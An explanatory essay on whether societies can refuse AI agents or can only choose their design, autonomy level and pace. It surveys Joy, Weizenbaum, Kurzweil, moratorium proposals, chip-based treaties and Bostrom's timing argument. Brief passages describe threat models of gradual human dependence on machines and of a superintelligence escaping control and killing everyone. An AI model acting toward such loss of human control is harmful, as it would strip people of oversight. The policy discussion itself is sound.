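# Whether Societies Can Refuse AI Agents or Only Choose How They Are Built

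## What it means to opt out of AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Companies sell agents that write software, fill in forms, shop online and run office procedures. Most agents combine a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text, with software that lets the model's output operate a browser, a file system or another program. People often disagree about what kind of choice a society has over agents. Some hold that it can refuse them, or at least the most dangerous ones. Others hold that agents will come whatever anyone decides, and that only their design, limits and pace are open to choice.

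### Agents and systems that only answer

A non-agentic AI, or tool AI, answers, predicts or explains but, unlike an agent, does not act in pursuit of goals. If someone asks such a system for a week in Lisbon on a fixed budget, it suggests flights and hotels, and the traveller then books and pays for them. If the flight has sold out, the traveller has to come back and ask again.

An AI agent carries out tasks that a chatbot would leave to the user. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes an agent that books flights, lodging and restaurant tables, taking into account the user's preference for a window seat and peanut allergy. If the best flight is full, it tries another airline. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a smaller example in which a user asks for a cinema ticket, and the agent checks showtimes and reviews, considers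 the user's past preferences and buys the ticket without being told to take each step. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can do harm directly. For example, a chatbot's bad hotel recommendation costs a traveller money only if the traveller books the room, but an agent could make the booking itself.

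The boundary between AI agents and other systems is less clear than the example suggests. According to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers have no accepted definition of "AI agent", and the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that his field has for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple. Instead of a definition, Chai and Railton prefer a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. By that list, a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to being an agent, and a society that refused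 agents in so broad a sense would have to refuse robot vacuum cleaners too.

For a rule that anyone could apply, something like the Index's test is more useful. Staufer and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it meets four conditions:

- it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user;
- it breaks a high-level objective into parts, which in practice means at least three uses of software tools on its own;
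- it can change things on a computer as well as read them;
- it copes with vague instructions across a range of tasks.

The test excludes chatbots that search the web, since they mostly retrieve and summarise. The choice of three tool uses is arbitrary, but a law would need to set some number.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

A system's autonomy level is how much of the deciding and acting it does without a person's approval. Engineers have long graded machines this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators can build on. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each defined by the role it leaves to the user. The table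 applies their levels to the trip instead of their own example, a research report on the economics of generative AI, and lists products they placed at each level in June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Who does what, and the control the user must have | The trip | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans; the system acts only on request or after approval | The user searches; the system summarises hotel reviews when asked | Microsoft Copilot |
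| L2, collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over at any point | The agent compares flights while the user chooses the hotel | OpenAI Operator |
| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work; the user gives feedback and can request changes | The agent asks about dates and budget, then books | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4, approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | The agent arranges everything and stops at the card payment | Devin |
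| L5, observer | The agent does everything; the user has an activity log and an emergency off switch | The agent books and pays; the user can read about it | Voyager |

Staufer and colleagues include only systems at L2 or above in their Index. By that standard, "no agents" means no systems above L1, although Feng and colleagues call L1 systems agents too.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability (how well the system performs) and agency (the range of things it can do). An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. One that can use a browser, a code editor and the user's files but keeps stopping to ask has more agency and less autonomy. The same model, with the same tools, can operate at any of the five levels of autonomy. If that is right, a society could refuse a level of autonomy without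 refusing the underlying model.

Chai and Railton give a reason to doubt that capability and autonomy are so cleanly separate. They regard acting as a main way of learning, and so as part of how AI systems become intelligent. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and, by its developers' account, got better as they removed human input. The two positions are compatible, since Feng and colleagues take capability as given and ask how to deploy it, while Chai and Railton ask where it came from. A developer could train a model by letting it act freely for months and then sell it at L1. A society that refused only high-autonomy products would still allow that training, and so would still have agents.

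An agent's autonomy level is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that earns money on its own with an L4 agent that needs a user's approval first. If the user approves with one careless click, the risks are about the same.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers set a higher threshold. Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, defines it as having greater abilities than all of humanity combined. Neither definition requires a high degree of autonomy, though most of the worry about superintelligence concerns highly autonomous systems.

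### Who refuses, what, which systems, and for how long

"Opting out" can mean a retired teacher refusing to install a shopping assistant or countries closing data centres by treaty. Such cases differ in four ways, and an argument that succeeds for one combination of these can fail for another.

What it means to opt out of AI agents depends partly on who is refusing. A person can decline to use them, which is all most people can do. A firm can decline to train them, sell them or let its staff use them. A state can ban any of these activities within its borders. A worldwide refusal requires either an agreement among the states that could build agents or control over something every builder needs. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre relies partly on the second approach, arguing that governments could verify and enforce limits through specialised chips because only a handful of companies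 make them.

Refusals also differ in the stage they apply to: research, training (the computation that produces a model), release, or use. A ban on use leaves the trained model on someone's disk, and a ban on training leaves existing models in service. A ban on research restricts knowledge, which is hard to take back once people have it. Chai and Railton describe the capacity both to develop and to deploy agents as widely distributed and hard to monitor or limit, but they think regulators can still control deployment in a number of areas.

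A refusal can also be limited to a class of system, defined by autonomy, capability, field (trading, say, or weapons) or some combination. Aguirre wants to keep out systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and would allow systems with one or two of these. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line by autonomy, at systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. This class differs from L5, which covers agents whose users have no means of stepping in. An agent that writes its own code without limits but stops to ask for a password would be fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues and L4 for Feng and colleagues. Anyone who proposes to ban "fully autonomous agents" therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

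Finally, refusals differ in duration. A society may give up a technology for good or adopt a moratorium, which halts it for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The 33,000 people who signed the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Aguirre's refusal is open-ended but conditional. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, humanity holds off "at least for a while", and he would allow more powerful and independent systems once people have the science and the institutions to build them safely. Pacing slows improvement in capabilities without halting development. It refuses no class of system, though for some years it may be hard to tell from a refusal.

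Chai and Railton mention, in the July 2026 update of their paper, that a White House intervention led to a temporary block on access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This case can be placed on all four lines, since the actor was a state, the action was on access, the targets were two named models, and the block was temporary. It is some evidence that a government can interrupt the availability of a system, but almost no evidence about whether anyone could keep a whole class of agents out of the world for thirty years.

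### The opt-out thesis and the design-only thesis

The opt-out thesis is that a society can effectively decide not to have AI agents, or a whole class of them. The design-only thesis is that someone will build AI agents in any case, and that a society can choose only their kind, limits and pace.

"Effectively" excludes bans that exist in law but not in practice. The refused systems must be absent, or so rare and weak that they make no practical difference, for as long as the society wants them gone. The refused class must also be one that somebody wants and could build, since any society can do without agents that nobody would buy.

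Aguirre holds the opt-out thesis for superhuman general AI, whose creation he calls "far from inevitable," and he proposes building tools instead. Chai and Railton come close to the design-only thesis when they write that it is "probably wishful thinking" to imagine that people can control the development or use of highly capable agents indefinitely. They doubt that control can be permanent, which leaves room for a long delay. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped to develop the neural networks behind current AI, thinks the opt-out thesis could be true at first and become false within a few years. He warned in Scientific American that once agents are in use their economic value will grow, and that by the time governments understand the danger it may be too late to stop them.

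A person can reject talk of inevitability without accepting the opt-out thesis. An essay in Prospect objects that much discussion of powerful AI leaves out the word "choice", but the choices it names are about how to develop the technology, so someone who holds the design-only thesis could agree with all of this.

The two theses also overlap. A society refuses agents altogether if it forbids every agent that anyone could build in some period. If it forbids only some of them, it also constrains the design of the others. For example, Mitchell and colleagues propose refusing fully autonomous agents, which would require all other agents to keep some human control. So a person who accepts that society can choose the kind of agent it gets has already accepted that it can refuse some kinds.

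The remaining disagreement is about how large R can be, how long it can last, and whether it can include agents that rich firms and powerful states badly want. The weak form of the design-only thesis denies only that R can be the whole of A. A strong form denies that R can include *any* class of great commercial or military value. A successful ban on fully autonomous agents would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

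### Three rules

The first option is a rule against agents altogether. The traveller goes back to a list of flights and a card form, and R is as large as it can be. For AI systems in general, however, this is still a rule about design, because developers could still build systems that read timetables and recommend hotels, provided they don't let them act. Developers would also have an incentive to make these systems as close to agents as the rule allows. For example, a travel site's system could plan the whole trip and have the customer press "next" nine times. A ban that covered only systems acting without approval for each action would allow this, although the system makes most of the decisions. Feng and colleagues would not count such a site as L1, because at L1 the user does the planning. A ban on agents would therefore have to cover planning too, which is harder to inspect than a payment.

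A rule against agents that make payments without human approval shapes how agents are designed, but it also bans one class of them. An agent booking a trip can find the flights and fill in the names, but it must then stop until the traveller looks at the total and confirms. In the table's terms, this is L4 with one compulsory condition. Because an L5 user has no way to approve anything, the rule bans all L5 agents except those that never handle money. The rule's weak point is the approval itself. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and they leave the question open. The rule also requires approval only for payments, so by the time the traveller sees the total, the agent has chosen the airline, the dates and the hotel, and may have sent a passport number to a booking site.

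The third rule forbids agents above a capability limit. Aguirre's version sets hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. A booking agent would fall far below such a cap, so the traveller would notice no change, but an L5 agent that empties a bank account would also be legal. The payment rule, by contrast, would permit a superintelligence that asked before buying anything. A cap on computation also covers systems that are not agents, such as a very large model that only answers questions. If developers learn to get more capability from the same computation, the cap has to come down to keep excluding the same class of systems. Of the three rules, this is the only one aimed mainly at systems that nobody has yet built, which probably makes it easier to adopt now than later, for the reason Bengio gives.

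### Whether a society can, should and will refuse

Both theses are about what a society *can* do. Whether it *should* refuse agents is a question about values and risks, and whether it *will* is a prediction. People often confuse these questions, most commonly by concluding that a society can't refuse agents because it won't.

Chai and Railton make all three kinds of claim. They predict that calls for a pause will probably not win general support. They add that a party that holds back while others do not may fall behind in countering malicious AI, which is a reason why a single country perhaps should not stop alone. Neither point shows that all countries together could not stop. Their remark about how widely the capacity to build agents has spread does bear on whether countries could stop, so it is the claim that a defender of the opt-out thesis has to answer.

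Aguirre separates the questions more sharply. He argues that the danger is a reason to refuse, that the chip supply makes refusal practical, and that what is missing is political and social will. A critic can fairly reply that it is odd to say society "can" refuse if no one could ever summon the will. This objection is stronger for the world as a whole than for a single state. A state can refuse agents if its government would succeed once it decided to and tried. The world has no government to make that decision, so its ability to refuse depends partly on whether rival states could reach an agreement and keep it, which is harder than the word "will" suggests.

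## The case for not building a technology at all

Anyone who wants a society to refuse a technology has to show that the danger justifies losing its benefits and that the refusal could hold. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, tried to show both in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He called for relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop a technology or not to pursue the knowledge behind it. Many later proposals to prohibit superintelligence have the same outline as his.

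### Joy's six premises

Joy wrote a personal essay and didn't number his steps, but his case rests on six premises:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics will produce things that can copy themselves.
2. Using these technologies will take knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities, so a small group will be able to do damage that used to take a state.
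3. People can't take knowledge back once it has spread.
4. Defences will not be ready in time, or will be about as dangerous as the things they defend against.
5. The benefits do not justify the risk of extinction.
6. Countries can agree to give up a technology and can check that the others have done so.

He concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge that leads to them.

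In Joy's view, these technologies differ from a bomb, which explodes only once, because they can copy themselves, so one robot can become many. His most vivid example comes from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler imagined artificial bacteria, tougher than real ones, that spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. The route to disaster is longer with robots. Joy expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough to make an intelligent robot, and that robots that make improved copies of themselves would then be only a small step away.

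These premises fit AI agents only in part. Training a leading AI model takes a very large data centre, contrary to premise 2. But the finished model is a file, which anyone who has it can copy, so Joy's worry about easily obtained knowledge applies better to releasing a model than to training one. He also thought that copying inside a computer network was mostly a nuisance, which at worst disables a machine or a network. That was reasonable when programs did little outside the network, but it is less reassuring if a program that copies itself can spend money or operate laboratory equipment.

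The essay also contains an argument that does not depend on self-replication. Joy found it in a passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned on the next page that Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people, had written it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. It describes people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. The machines gain this power gradually, without seizing it or being handed it at any particular moment.

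This seems a more direct argument against AI agents than the one about replicators, since people use agents to hand over decisions. It is also a reason to refuse early, because each year of dependence makes refusal harder. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about a related scenario, in which people merge with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which is what worries those who accept the dependence argument.

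On premise 5, Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both estimates are personal judgements, but the premise can hold even if the risk is much lower, as long as extinction is as bad as Joy thinks.

Joy expected the most trouble with premise 6. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him, but he admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police because companies were developing them for sale. He thought inspection becomes more difficult as forbidden work gets harder to distinguish from permitted work. He wanted inspectors in physical facilities and on computer networks, new protection for trade secrets so that companies could let the inspectors in, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even if doing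 so seriously harmed them.

### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not have

Joy wanted to keep certain machines from existing because they might kill everyone. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had argued in 1976 for refusing some machines even if they worked well. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a person typed and turning them into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts how startled Weizenbaum was when people quickly became emotionally involved with it.

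In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but he thought people ought not to give them such tasks. A computer might even reach the correct decision, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a longer extract, in which Weizenbaum adds that since people now have no way of making computers wise, they ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

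Weizenbaum's two reasons differ in how long they hold. His argument from wisdom is qualified by the word "now", so it would lapse if somebody built a wise computer. His argument that computers decide on unacceptable bases would still hold, since it concerns how the computer decides and not how well. Anyone who relies on Weizenbaum to keep AI agents out of courtrooms has to choose between them. The argument from wisdom is easier to accept, but it gets weaker as AI systems improve. The other requires explaining why a sound decision by a machine still wrongs the person it affects.

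Weizenbaum began such an account in 1972, when he wrote that no human is responsible any longer for the machine's output, so people have no basis for challenging it. Suppose an AI agent at a benefits office rejects a claim. The claimant may be able to appeal, but nobody in the office made the judgement, and perhaps nobody there can defend it.

*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) restates the book's case as a three-step argument: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore experience that language can't describe; therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, disputed the first step. He argued that people sometimes want others to treat them as less than whole persons, as in voting,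 where everyone is deliberately anonymous. His alternative to refusal was a competent manager who understands the basis of a program's decisions and stays willing to overrule it. Programmers can make this easier by building programs that show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. This design proposal meets the worry about responsibility only if managers really do overrule the program when it is wrong.

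Weizenbaum was less convincing when he also argued that researchers should give up some projects altogether. In Stephen Downes's summary, Weizenbaum's criteria ruled out work that should disgust a civilised person even to contemplate, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Speech recognition is now on most telephones. It may have had the side effects he feared, but few people would say that its inventors should have stopped. Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century, on energy or transport for example, would have unforeseeable side effects. He was more troubled that Weizenbaum questioned whether scientists need to give any reasons for stopping dangerous research. Buchanan argued that neither the public nor legislators could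 make an informed decision without them.

Weizenbaum's narrower rule, that computers should not be given tasks that require wisdom, survives. It would allow a travel agent program to pick a hotel, which needs no wisdom in his sense, but would not allow an agent to sentence a defendant. A society could adopt the rule without capping anyone's computing power. It could also do so alone, since a country that keeps human judges loses little if its neighbours don't.

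### Where the replies to Joy land

Kurzweil, whose book had alarmed Joy, accepted most of Joy's fears and often defended him against critics who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) distinguished broad relinquishment, which abandons a whole field such as nanotechnology, from fine-grained relinquishment, which forbids particular dangerous things within it.

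He had two reasons for rejecting the broad kind, apart from its cost. First, nanotechnology follows from a general trend towards smaller components, and many groups with different goals contribute to it, so no one could cancel it like a single project. Second, a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment included a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that engineers should not develop physical things able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also cited a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Under a design called the Broadcast Architecture, each machine would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could cut the machine off.

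Both guidelines have the weakness Kurzweil saw in broad bans, since a terrorist has no reason to follow an ethical guideline. He therefore added regulators, technical defences and surveillance. The claim about work going underground is strongest where the work is easy to hide, so it applies well to a biology laboratory but much less well to a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

Kurzweil was also more confident than Joy about defences. He pointed to self-replicating computer viruses, which people had feared would destroy the networks they spread through. By his estimate, antivirus measures had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected the response to deadlier replicators to be far more intense. But defenders against computer viruses have had thousands of chances to learn from failure, and they might not get a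 second chance against something that could kill most people.

The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to forgo. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance, and argued that people who can't settle that in hindsight can hardly judge future technologies. This is an argument against any plan to sort technologies by their net benefit. Joy asked a cruder question, whether a technology could plausibly end human life, which people can answer without weighing all its benefits and harms. They would still have to judge how likely that is, and Dertouzos's scepticism has some force there.

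John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They meant that he projected the path of a technology as if governments, courts, protesters and customers would do nothing. Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s futurists predicted a small reactor for every home, but protests, regulators, treaties and accidents slowed the industry to a crawl. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds that as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the real number was about 100.

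Brown and Duguid's more recent case is genetically modified crops. One maize variety, StarLink, earned Aventis less than a million dollars in licences, then cost it hundreds of millions when traces turned up where they shouldn't have. They inferred that biotechnology, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, was no longer so. Joy's essay, however, reports that by 2000 more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other forms of life. Public resistance slowed the technology and changed where companies could sell it, but did not eliminate it.

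Brown and Duguid's examples suggest that societies have more power to stop technologies than Joy feared, so their criticism of him need not count against refusal. They objected to his gloom and to a remedy that relied on the consciences of individual scientists, which they thought weak next to the threat he described. Their technical forecasts have held up less well and now offer less reassurance. In 2000 they wrote that robots couldn't learn in any significant way and that fluent talking machines were far off. Their suggestion that society should limit self-replicating things through the materials they depend on has held up better. For AI systems, those materials would include chips and electricity.

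### What current proposals would forbid

The open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories carried on, and no government imposed one. Many ordinary products now use models better than GPT-4, which shows how quickly such a threshold can become outdated.

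Newer proposals mostly aim at superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Its signatories include prominent AI scientists, Nobel laureates and faith leaders. The Statement is about a sentence long and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to determine whether a system is superintelligent.

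Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords and a former minister, took up the same demand during the AI summit in New Delhi in 2026. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* asks Britain to lead negotiations for an international agreement. Hunt would let beneficial applications continue and aim regulation at the most powerful models. He answers the claim that rivals would carry on regardless by arguing that no country gains from losing control of its own military systems. He adds that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt's article doesn't say how anyone would verify the agreement. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, made a more urgent appeal in September 2026. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments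 to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They therefore propose international monitoring of all large collections of AI chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research on more efficient AI techniques. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored warnings, they would have other countries destroy it.

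MIRI's Technical Governance Team has turned similar ideas into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and further training of existing models that takes more than 10^23. They would track AI chips, check what their owners use them for, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes it easier to cheat on the agreement. The draft is meant to preserve access to current AI applications.

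| Proposal | What it forbids | Until when | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories volunteer; otherwise governments step in |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in | None specified |
| Hunt | Developing superintelligence | The foreseeable future | An international agreement, terms left open |
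| Yudkowsky and Soares | Work towards superintelligence, including research on efficiency | Open-ended | Monitoring of chips, and force as a last resort |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above fixed amounts of computation, and some research | Until development can proceed without the risks | Chip tracking and checks on chip use |

None of the proposals in the table would take away an agent that books flights. Someone could support all of them and still believe that society can only choose how ordinary agents work. The proposals are far narrower than a refusal of AI agents, and closer to Aguirre's proposal to keep out only the most capable and independent systems.

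Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone is hard to enforce before it is too late. A cap on computation is easier to enforce, but it also restricts many other models. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times the computation the draft treaty allows, so the treaty would forbid training even a model of that size from scratch. The treaty's limit on further training is lower still, which matters for agents in particular because developers use that stage to teach a model to carry out long tasks. Today's agents would remain available under such a treaty, but they would improve much more slowly. The public might notice this much more than they would expect from a ban on "superintelligence".

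Pollsters who ask about prohibition rarely ask about that trade-off. The Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter and the Statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who want proof of safety, and the second group might accept quite different laws from the first. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, and 60 percent supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors campaign for the kind of restrictions their polls found support for. The results are good evidence that support for a ban extends beyond a fringe, but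 weak evidence that voters would accept the trade-off.

### The cost of waiting

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. Joy thought that people's material needs have limits and that near immortality isn't worth a higher risk of extinction, but that answer will not satisfy a patient. A more practical answer is that a narrow prohibition needn't affect most treatments. Hunt makes this point when he denies that Britain would have to sacrifice growth.

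The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a version of the objection that applies even to a narrow prohibition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers what would be best for people alive now, leaving future generations aside. Under present conditions they will all die, but superintelligence might cure ageing if it went well. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal illness. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player gains nothing by pulling the trigger.

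Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If everyone kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97 percent.

That argument against refusal compares building now with never building, but most of the proposals above ask for a delay until conditions improve. The same accounting applies to a one-year delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year, and those who die during the delay would miss the benefits. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Further delay is worthwhile only while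 safety research keeps reducing the risk at that rate.

The disagreement therefore depends on how fast a pause would make superintelligence safer. In many scenarios, Bostrom prefers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because he thinks researchers learn most from the system in front of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a laboratory that has got that far may already have lost control. Bostrom's result also depends on whose lives count. Someone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, because those generations lose everything if humanity dies out and comparatively little if the benefits come late. In using the figure of 1,400 years, he also assumes that only superintelligence could greatly extend life. If more limited AI systems could deliver a good part of the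 medicine, people would give up much less by refusing superintelligence.

### The surveillance that enforcement may need

Max More, a philosopher who champions the use of technology to overcome human limits, attacked premise 6 in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy because six billion people would not cooperate voluntarily, and said that adding coercion would make it a "frightening dystopia." Joy had already conceded much of this, since he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

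This objection also applies to allowing a technology. Kurzweil wanted to let most research continue, and he too called for computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement to catch misuse. If small groups can do enormous harm, somebody will want to watch them whether or not the technology is legal. A society that permits the technology may even watch more people, because more of them will have the dangerous tools.

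How intrusive a prohibition would be depends on what inspectors have to look for. Under Joy's regime, they would have had to find a few forbidden experiments among many ordinary ones in biology and nanotechnology. Their task is easier under a regime based on AI chips. A server with eight advanced chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even Yudkowsky and Soares's very low threshold would leave almost all households alone. But universities and many medium-sized firms would have to let strangers check what their machines were doing.

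Restrictions on research are harder to defend on these grounds. Chips sit in buildings, but a more efficient training method can be an idea in somebody's head or a few pages in an email. To stop such ideas, a government would need to monitor researchers and their correspondence, and punish some of them for publishing. Yet without those restrictions, inspectors would have to keep lowering the cap on computation as training methods improved, perhaps eventually to the level of home computers. A long prohibition would therefore need either control over research or increasingly close surveillance of computers. A short one might need neither, which is an argument for using that time to make AI safer and not merely to postpone it.

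## Theories of how far societies choose their technologies

Kurzweil's claim that nobody could cancel nanotechnology is a modest case of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. Determinists hold that each step in technology's development follows from the last, whatever people want, and that a society's technology largely determines how its members work, trade and govern themselves.

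Only the claim about origins threatens the opt-out thesis. A country could be free to choose whether to build railways, and then find that they change its towns and working hours in ways nobody voted for. Similarly, evidence that smartphones changed courtship doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped smartphones. If technologies have such strong effects, people have more reason to consider refusing them, and Joy's case for relinquishment depends on this reasoning.

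### Ellul, Heilbroner and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, that people don't really choose their techniques. By "technique" he meant all the methods that people have rationally worked out for efficiency, in offices and propaganda as much as in factories. In his view, once someone has measured the alternatives, the most efficient method wins. When surgeons become able to perform a new operation, for example, it becomes part of surgery without their deciding whether it should exist.

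A method is efficient only relative to an aim. An agent that books a holiday in four seconds is very efficient if the aim is a booked holiday, but less so if the aim is for the traveller to know what he has agreed to. Ellul would reply that modern societies have stopped arguing about aims. If so, that is a habit, and people can change it. Ellul allowed for this in his foreword to the American edition, where he denied being a fatalist and described his book as an account of what will happen if people give up their responsibility for values.

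In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued that the steam mill followed the hand mill because technology advances along one main path. As evidence, he pointed out that several people often make the same invention around the same time, that inventors rarely leap far ahead of existing knowledge, and that experts can often predict the next steps. He explained this pattern by arguing that engineers can build only what the science and industry of their day allow.

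Simultaneous invention makes it hard to stop a technology by persuading a few inventors, since others are probably close behind. But Heilbroner's evidence is better on the order of inventions than on their necessity. The fact that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill doesn't show that it was inevitable. His examples are also inventions that people wanted and worked on, so they can't show what would have happened if governments had tried hard to prevent one. Heilbroner thought determinism was true mainly of one period, when capitalism had freed technical change and the institutions that might guide it were still weak. If he was right, a society could gain the power to refuse a technology by building better institutions.

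Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, drew his most useful distinction for the two theses in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980). He separated the "yes or no" decision to adopt a technology, as in disputes over dams, pesticides and nuclear reactors, from later decisions about its features. A power company may win permission to build a line and still face disputes over its route and towers. Growers in California had a working tomato harvester before anyone added electronic sorters, and the sorters changed who gained wealth and power from the machine. Winner considered both kinds of decision important. He thought people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix what they chose.

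Winner also examined the belief that some technologies are tied to particular political orders. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships need strict authority under any economic system, because someone must coordinate the work. Winner distinguished technologies that *require* a social arrangement from those that are *compatible* with one. He thought the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command even in a democracy. Supporters of solar power claimed only that it suits local self-government.

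This distinction affects how much a society loses if it can choose only the design of its AI agents. If agents require the gradual dependence on machines that Kaczynski described, as the bomb requires a chain of command, then only refusing them will prevent it, however well they are designed. If agents are merely compatible with that dependence, a society can use them and still avoid it by insisting on human approval and keeping its own people competent. The payment rule for travel agents is based on this second view.

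### The bicycle and the boiler

In a 1984 study of the bicycle, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea that technology develops along a single path. They found that people in the 1870s disagreed about what the high-wheeled bicycle was, though it now looks like a clumsy step towards the modern one. Athletic young men saw an exciting machine that showed off their nerve, while many women and older men saw a dangerous one that they could not ride. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how different social groups find different problems in the same object and so want different designs.

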